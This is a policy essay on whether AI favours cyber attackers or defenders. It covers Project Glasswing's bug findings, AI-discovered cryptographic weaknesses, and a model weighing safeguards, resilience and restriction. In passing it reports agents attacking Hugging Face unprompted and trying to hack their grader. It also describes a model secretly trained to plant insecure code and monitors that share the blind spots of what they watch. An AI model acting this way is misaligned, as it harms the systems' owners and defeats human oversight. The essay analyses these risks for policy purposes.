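The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability. It often favours attackers because they need only one way in. If a bank fixes 90 per cent of the flaws in its software and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one is still open is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the bank fixes 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from fixing the last tenth of the flaws.

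Defenders also have advantages. They can read the program's source code and look for flaws before its release, and one repair can protect every copy. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) discusses an argument from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that a program contains a finite number of defects, so AI tools could eventually remove them all. He accepts that this may happen, but thinks attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time, partly because those with similar tools will probably find the same flaws before defenders can distribute the repairs.

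Earlier tools for finding software flaws are a more encouraging precedent. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each possible path. For years both have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these nevertheless became core defensive tools. People working on defence paid for much of their development, and a company testing its own software has deeper access to it than an outsider.

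That history is reassuring about the long run, but Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect. A fuzzer finds crashes but usually leaves a person to work out how to turn one into a break-in, whereas Mythos Preview can do both. The organisations that benefited most from the older tools also had security staff to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

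### The defender's lead

Defenders do better if they get a new capability some time before attackers do. Toner calls this lead an adaptation buffer and explains that it always runs out because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. An attacker trying to break into a power grid only needs a model that is good enough for the job, which may be far from the best one available.

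A simple rule shows what the lead is worth:

exposure = time needed to fix a weakness − defender's lead

A system is not exposed if fixing it takes no longer than the lead. With a four-month lead, a browser whose makers repair a flaw and update users' computers within one month is never exposed, while hospital equipment that takes 18 months to repair or replace is exposed for 14 months. A seven-month lead would fully protect anything that takes up to seven months to fix, but the hospital equipment would still be exposed for 11 months.

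Toner suggests gaining time either by delaying the wide release of a capability or by forecasting it earlier, so that people can begin preparing before any model has it. If the hospital started replacing its equipment ten months before defenders got the new model, its exposure would fall from 14 months to four. For slow organisations, forecasts could therefore help more than a slightly longer delay would, but they work only for dangers that somebody can describe.

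The rule depends on defenders starting work on the first day and attackers having to wait for a model of their own, and neither is certain. A hospital may not hear about the danger for months, and an attacker might steal a model or trick a commercial one into helping. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case defenders would have no lead.

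### How long the lead is now

Open-weight models give a rough measure of the lead, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Researchers estimate how long these models take to match the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares the two on an index that combines many tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index for cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier top scores.

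| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores | 93 days |

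Four months is thus a reasonable estimate of closed models' lead over open models in general ability, and their lead in cyber skills may be somewhat longer. The gap could shrink, since Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

These estimates may understate the lead of a few well-connected defenders. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still keeping it from the public. OpenAI also planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A small hospital outside such programmes may get the capability no earlier than a criminal does, which would leave it with almost no lead unless its suppliers do the defensive work for it.

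In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that hospitals and water plants were among the targets they feared for. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also thought decisive action could make computer systems much more secure than before. Some signatories sell the models and security products that defenders would need, but their estimate of the time available agrees with the independent measurements.

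### What Project Glasswing achieved

Glasswing is the largest public test of giving defenders a lead. In the first month, most of its roughly 50 partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are the browser-like cases in the rule, where the people who find a flaw also control the code and can send out the fix. Rescorla adds that Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, so its success does not show that defenders would win if attackers had the model too.

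Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, has been much slower. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

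Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. That figure slightly understates how well they were keeping up, because many reports were recent and 3,225 had gone out without an outside review, so some may be mistaken. Even so, Claude models were finding possible flaws far faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but such an early average can include only repairs that were already finished. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

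The security company VulnCheck considers the project a failure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 more since September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains why this count is lower than 629. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every repair maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of what defenders have gained. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but agrees that maintainers have to do too much of the work.

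Garrity makes two other observations that are harder to interpret. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would produce the same result, since its purpose is to repair flaws before anyone uses them. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, which VulnCheck had predicted would happen if the wait was too long. If other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too, which makes early access more valuable and each month of delay more dangerous.

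Maintainers have also had to spend time on mistaken reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. AI can find flaws cheaply, but too many false alarms can slow volunteers' work on important repairs.

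A repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving less time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use. A hospital that has to test each update with its scanners and drug pumps before installing it may therefore be in more danger just after a repair is released than just before, while a browser that updates itself overnight is fairly safe from such attacks.

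Some of this can improve with effort. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic plans to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to repairing them and distributing the repairs. AI could also remove whole classes of flaws, including ones nobody has found. Many old programs are written in languages that allow memory-handling mistakes attackers can exploit, and newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Rewriting a large program used to cost too much, but Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Fable model moved Bun, a sizeable program, to Rust in less than two weeks. This is the best example so far of an AI defence that does not depend on a list of known flaws, although Rescorla warns that engineers can't easily review so much new code and may have to trust the AI that wrote it.

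### Finding weaknesses in cryptography first

Claude's work on HAWK shows how much easier defence is before anyone depends on a system. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics and built an attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

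For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended strength. The time to fix, in the rule's terms, was zero because nobody was using HAWK yet and nothing had to be repaired.

Simon Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work. The world is replacing its older encryption and signature methods, so AI can test the replacements before everyone adopts them. Green's optimism depends on AI not solving all of the underlying mathematical problems.

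AI has also found weaknesses in methods that people do depend on. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the American government promptly and withheld their methods. Both also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

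Here developers found a danger before any known attacker did, but the defence came from cryptographers rather than AI. They had spent nearly a decade developing post-quantum standards because they feared quantum computers. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so they also avoid the weaknesses that AI has now found. A safeguard against one hazard thus protected people from another that few of its designers had in mind. Without it, the companies would have known about a serious danger but had no defence ready to recommend.

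Organisations around the world still have to install the new standards. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call for a faster change. If a smaller organisation needed three years to switch and attackers rediscovered the weaknesses after one, it would be exposed for two years. The companies have not named the algorithms, but if the weaknesses affect encryption, late replacement would also not protect messages that an attacker has already copied and stored. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies could hardly have avoided that, since few organisations would hurry to replace a working system without being told why.

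### Vaccines, persuasion and AI that people cannot trust

Software is an unusually good case for defence because a repair costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days, so cutting the design time to an hour would have brought it to people less than a week sooner. Toner thinks that using a newer model's medical knowledge to make vaccines against viruses designed with an older model could work to some extent in some cases, as one part of a broader strategy.

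Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so defenders can intervene at each step. Rescorla similarly expects most defence to happen outside the model, through restrictions on ingredients and checks on suspicious orders. These measures could make biology more favourable to defenders than the speed of vaccine production suggests. But they depend little on AI, and they would become less effective if automated laboratories removed the need for practical skill.

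Defence against persuasion and fakes depends on what the public will accept and use. Software can't reliably recognise everything that AI generates, so Rescorla prefers to prove that genuine material is genuine. One system, C2PA, attaches a digital signature to a photograph when the camera takes it. But messaging apps often strip the signature, most browsers don't display it, and a determined forger may be able to extract a camera's signing key. The system is useful only if camera makers, editing programs, websites and readers all adopt it. Even then, it would not protect people from faked phone calls, such as one in 2025 that imitated a daughter's voice to ask her mother for $15,000.

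An AI system could argue people out of false beliefs, but a government that used one on its own citizens would create a new hazard of manipulation. The most powerful defensive use of AI against persuasion may therefore be one that a free society should refuse. Repairing a browser does not raise this problem, because it does not require changing the users' minds.

The symmetry argument comes close to assuming its own conclusion when the hazard is loss of control. If people need AI to keep a powerful AI system in check, they need at least one capable system they can trust, and the lack of one is the original problem. Toner leaves loss of control out of her strategy because people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of dangerous tools, but no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

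### Building defences first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022), distinguishing technologies that make a risky one safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk.

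Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called a related idea d/acc in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and differential. Buterin wants people to build quickly but favour inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filtering, more secure software and tools that help the public judge what is true. He prefers defences that do not need a powerful authority to run them, since that authority could itself become a danger.

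Much of the appeal of finishing a defence six months sooner is that it removes as much exposure as delaying attackers by six months, without restricting anyone. The post-quantum standards are the best evidence that this can work. If cryptographers had waited for proof of an attack before starting on them, the exposure might have lasted a decade.

The idea of building defences first fits general-purpose AI less well than it fits cryptography. The general improvements that made Mythos Preview good at breaking into software also made it better at repairing it, so a developer cannot build such a model's defensive abilities first. People can control who uses the model first and what they build with it, so the argument again depends on the defender's lead.

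Choosing what to build also requires some foresight. Clean air would reduce the spread of nearly any airborne disease, known or unknown, but someone first has to decide that preventing airborne disease is worth the money. Buterin's programme therefore covers unlisted threats if they belong to a broad kind that people already recognise, but it offers less protection against kinds of harm that nobody has imagined.

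### Slow defenders and unreliable ones

A criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital first has to approve a budget, train its staff, test the product and perhaps wait for a contract to end. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change most workplaces slowly for reasons like these, but they accept that attackers do not face the same delays.

The last organisations to install a repair matter more than the average one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need a repair, and each month half of those without it install it. After a four-month lead, about 94 per cent of the hospitals are protected, but an attacker can search for the 60 or so that are not. Defenders could use AI to find and help the remaining hospitals, which would probably protect more of them than another improvement in finding flaws.

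Defensive AI may also be misaligned. A monitor has to see what other AI systems do, and an agent that repairs a hospital's network needs permission to change it, so either could do serious damage if its goals or judgement were wrong. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were taking part in security tests, the same kind of work that defenders want AI to do. Somebody could also corrupt a model deliberately. Rescorla describes how a programming model could be secretly trained to write insecure code for particular customers, who would have trouble telling the deliberate flaws from ordinary mistakes.

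Using one model to check another helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful act in 20. If their failures are independent, a harmful act gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the model and shares its blind spots, it might miss nearly all the harmful acts, and the rate would be close to one in 1,000.

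Rescorla advises treating a model as if it were fully malicious and limiting what it can do. A hospital could, for example, let an AI system suggest repairs but require an engineer to approve and install them. This is sensible, but checking uses up some of the lead. Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two of Anthropic's researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct, which is about a quarter of a four-month lead.

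## Whether resilience, targeted safeguards or restriction follows

Restricting AI is a third possible response to open-ended hazards, alongside resilience and targeted safeguards. It is one way to lengthen the defenders' lead if checking an AI system's work can use up a quarter of it. In 2026, several well-known writers agreed that AI brings dangers nobody can fully foresee but recommended opposite policies.

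### One chokepoint or many defences

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology and accepted that the economy still looked much as they had predicted. But he thought the comparison with earlier inventions might fail if AI began to improve itself. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also argued that AI's risks are unusual because even the developers do not know them in advance. He concluded that AI was abnormal and could understand a plan to treat it that way, which "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling products that are too dangerous, but he did not specify the regulations.

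In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. An emergency order against releasing a model would have all three features. They think such measures are sometimes justified, but that each feature raises the standard of proof.

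Kapoor and Narayanan object to restriction mainly because it relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is hard to avoid in making nuclear weapons, yet limiting their spread has still taken an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on advanced chips as a modest measure but doubt that they keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long. A cheaper way of training models could defeat the policy, leaving a country that had relied on restriction with little else in place.

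Spreading defences across several layers can avoid a single point of failure. Suppose a restriction on models stops 80 per cent of would-be biological attackers. Suppose also that screening of DNA orders, controls on materials and police work each independently stop half, so together they stop 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³). If the restriction fails, it stops nobody, but if screening fails, the other two layers still stop 75 per cent. This works because an attacker has to get past every layer. Spreading defences across a thousand hospitals works much less well, because an attacker can choose the weakest one.

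Kapoor and Narayanan also recall restrictions that now look mistaken. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The American government put export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases are fair warnings about overreach, but they are weaker evidence about the most dangerous AI models, because neither bomb instructions nor encryption could have helped one person kill millions.

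Kapoor and Narayanan attribute governments' neglect of resilience to the number of people who would have to cooperate. Legislators must fund it, agencies must share information, and schools, hospitals and power companies must act on that information, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This explanation is convincing, but it also weakens their proposal, because a government that cannot organise resilience cannot rely on it. They concede that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

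### Slowing down to buy time

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted an "option to buy time" rather than an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when a country, or the whole world, develops AI above a given level of capability.

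In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies soon supported the call.

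In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would start with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide. A coordinated slowdown might protect leading companies, including his, from competition, which is a reason to examine the details closely but does not make the argument wrong.

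Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but considered stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. If China refused a deal, he would support resuming development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China.

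Surprises can also be a reason to improve lists of hazards. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast (2026), in *Cyber attacks?*, want organisations to use a slowdown to practise imagining unlikely but severe failures, and to make this part of testing and governance.

### Narrow restrictions and an unpredictable disaster

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts a version of the open-ended premise in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of developments that nobody could have predicted in detail. In one of his examples, people blame AI for job losses and terrorists use it in an attack that falls short of catastrophe. The American government panics and withdraws new models from general use, and a secret race with China ends with one side striking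 first.

Barak wants restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He fears that broad restrictions would leave the best AI in the hands of a few people, and in his example a panicked restriction helps cause the disaster. He regards a model's refusal to discuss biological weapons as a way to gain time for stronger defences, such as DNA screening and early detection of viruses. His position is consistent, but a risk has to be described before anyone can measure it, so narrow restrictions would do little about the outcome he considers most likely. To address that outcome, he has to rely on resilience, technical safety and public oversight.

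The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, objects to waiting for better measurements. Its 2025 paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for treating catastrophic misalignment as "speculative". The group recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed Covid because predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a similar mistake, acting as if a danger they are very uncertain about were certainly absent. The Covid warning is a good one, but it applies less well to writers who recommend resilience against catastrophes. It also leaves open what to do, since in March 2020 it would have justified buying masks as well as closing borders.

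### What decides between the policies

The choice between resilience and restriction depends heavily on whether one believes AI will soon improve itself faster than people can adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. In a note that September, he wrote that a fully automatic version of this process might be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Narayanan, a leading advocate of resilience, doubts that it is close, while Amodei, who heads an AI company, thinks an early form has begun. Both still see the process as a good candidate for restriction.

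People also disagree about whether a restriction can last. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restriction can gain only months, because imitators follow so closely behind leading models, and that society should use that time to build resilience. Lifland likewise thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the years he wants, but he concludes that the two countries need an agreement. The choice depends partly on whether one thinks negotiating and verifying such an agreement would be harder than preparing thousands of separate organisations.

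Extra time also helps only if people use it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, and he fears that their response to AI will be more like their response to climate change. He therefore finds a pause more attractive for safety researchers than for society at large. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) explains the appeal of matching the speed of AI development to the readiness of security and resilience measures, but says that nobody yet knows how this would work.

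People also disagree about who can be trusted with control. Kapoor and Narayanan's original Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience measures into four groups. Three should help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building expertise and cooperation, and practical measures such as early-warning systems. The fourth includes open models and more competition between developers, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would even make governments more adaptable, because tightening sanctions on terrorists, for instance, is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project nevertheless calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and much of the remaining disagreement concerns the fourth group.

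### A small decision model

A calculation can show how much some of these beliefs matter. Suppose a fixed budget goes entirely to targeted safeguards or entirely to general resilience. Four numbers decide which removes more risk:

- *a* is the share of listed risk that targeted safeguards remove.
- *b* is the share of recoverable risk that resilience removes.
- *u* is the share of all risk that comes from unlisted hazards.
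- *r* is the share of risk that is recoverable, meaning that people would survive and still be able to repair the damage.

Targeted safeguards win if

*a*(1 − *u*) > *br*

In the simpler comparison under premise 2, *r* was the overall effect of resilience. Here that effect is *b* times *r*. For now, the model treats listed and unlisted risks as equally recoverable.

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.6, resilience removes 12 per cent of all risk. Targeted safeguards remove more until the listed share falls below 0.12/0.5, or 0.24, so resilience is the better choice only if *u* exceeds 0.76. The table shows how that threshold changes with the other numbers.

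| Change | Resilience wins if *u* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Safeguards work half as well (*a* = 0.25) | 0.52 |
| Safeguards nearly eliminate listed risk (*a* = 0.9) | 0.87 |
| Resilience works twice as well (*b* = 0.4) | 0.52 |
| Resilience works half as well (*b* = 0.1) | 0.88 |
| All risk is recoverable (*r* = 1) | 0.60 |
| Little risk is recoverable (*r* = 0.2) | 0.92 |
| *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.7 together | 0.475 |

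The three moderate changes in the last row together lower the threshold further than doubling *b* does. Someone slightly more pessimistic about safeguards and slightly more optimistic about resilience can therefore reach a very different conclusion.

The threshold is higher if unlisted risk is less recoverable than listed risk, as it would be if there were undiscovered ways to destroy civilisation. If only 20 per cent of unlisted risk is recoverable, compared with 60 per cent of listed risk, the threshold rises from 0.76 to about 0.90. The threshold also rises if safeguards have unplanned benefits, as the post-quantum standards did. If safeguards removed even a tenth of unlisted risk, resilience would be the better choice only when *u* exceeded 0.95.

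Restriction can be added to the comparison by assuming that slower development removes a share *c* of all risk, whether or not that risk is listed or recoverable. Restriction then removes more risk than resilience if *c* exceeds *br*, which is 12 per cent in the example. The unlisted share, *u*, does not affect this result, so a high *u* is a reason to doubt safeguards that depend on a list but not a reason to prefer resilience to restriction. A low *r* favours restriction, because slowing down can prevent harms from which nobody would recover.

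The model leaves out the drawbacks of slower development, such as delays to new medicines. Restriction could also increase some risks, for example by concentrating power. If it removed 20 per cent of the original risk but added new risk equal to half of that, the net reduction would be 10 per cent, slightly less than resilience achieves. If the extra time improves both safeguards and backups, restriction is partly a way of raising *a* and *b* rather than an alternative to doing so.

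### Why a mixture usually wins

So far the whole budget has gone to one side, and its effect has been proportional to its size. In practice people do the cheapest and most useful work first, so further spending achieves less. Suppose the effect grows with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole budget would. The next table shows the share of all risk that each plan removes, using the original values of *a*, *b* and *r*.

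| Unlisted share *u* | Safeguards only | Resilience only | Best mixture | Resilience's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% | 12% | 46.6% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 12% | 39.4% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 12% | 27.7% | 19% |
| 0.76 | 12% | 12% | 17.0% | 50% |

The mixture is best in every row because the first pound spent on resilience does more than the last pound spent on safeguards. These figures count some reductions twice, since a safeguard and a backup may both protect against the same attack. Counting them once lowers the best share for resilience in the second row from 9 per cent to about 4 per cent, but the mixture is still best. A mixture may not be best if a measure, such as a backup generator, is useless until it is complete.

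The best use of extra money also depends on how much society already spends on each approach. If resilience received only 1 per cent of the budget and *u* were 0.25, the next pound would do about twice as much there as in safeguards, even after allowing for the overlap. This partly supports *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which calls for a "broad portfolio of defenses" and argues that resilience is the most neglected part and should become central. On these numbers, resilience deserves more money if it is that neglected, but it becomes central only if *u* is very high or the other inputs are much more favourable.

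### Which numbers the evidence constrains

Expert judgement gives some support for *a*. Experts in the Delphi study expected mitigation to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 40 to 60 per cent for most of the worst risks. But they were imagining a broad set of measures, some of which might count as resilience, and the study did not give them a fixed budget.

The evidence on *u* is weaker. Past technologies suggested a tenth to a third, and a few forecasters' estimates implied about a quarter for mass deaths from all causes. If a quarter is right and *a* and *r* keep their original values, resilience would have to remove more than 62.5 per cent of recoverable risk to beat safeguards, which seems very unlikely for the same money. Still, the historical record cannot rule out a large *u*, because only survivors could have kept it.

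Forecasts of extinction put a rough upper limit on *r*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the specialists' median forecasts of extinction and catastrophe suggest that about 70 per cent of the risk would leave survivors, and the superforecasters' suggest about 89 per cent. Dividing one median by another is crude, and survivors might still live under a permanent dictatorship or have lost control to AI, so the true *r* could be much lower.

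The evidence barely narrows the possible values of *b*. The Covid studies suggest that preparedness helped somewhat, but they do not show how much protection a given sum would buy against AI hazards. The value of *c* is just as uncertain, because no country has tried a long slowdown of AI.

The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of the losses from listed hazards, but an insurer cannot price an attack that nobody has described. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that such estimates lack a sound basis. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too, with the middle half of estimates on one forecasting site running from 16 to 40 per cent for a nuclear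 war before 2050.

Hospitals and power companies could begin to measure *b* without forecasting what AI will do, by running the same shutdown exercise before and after paying for new backups.
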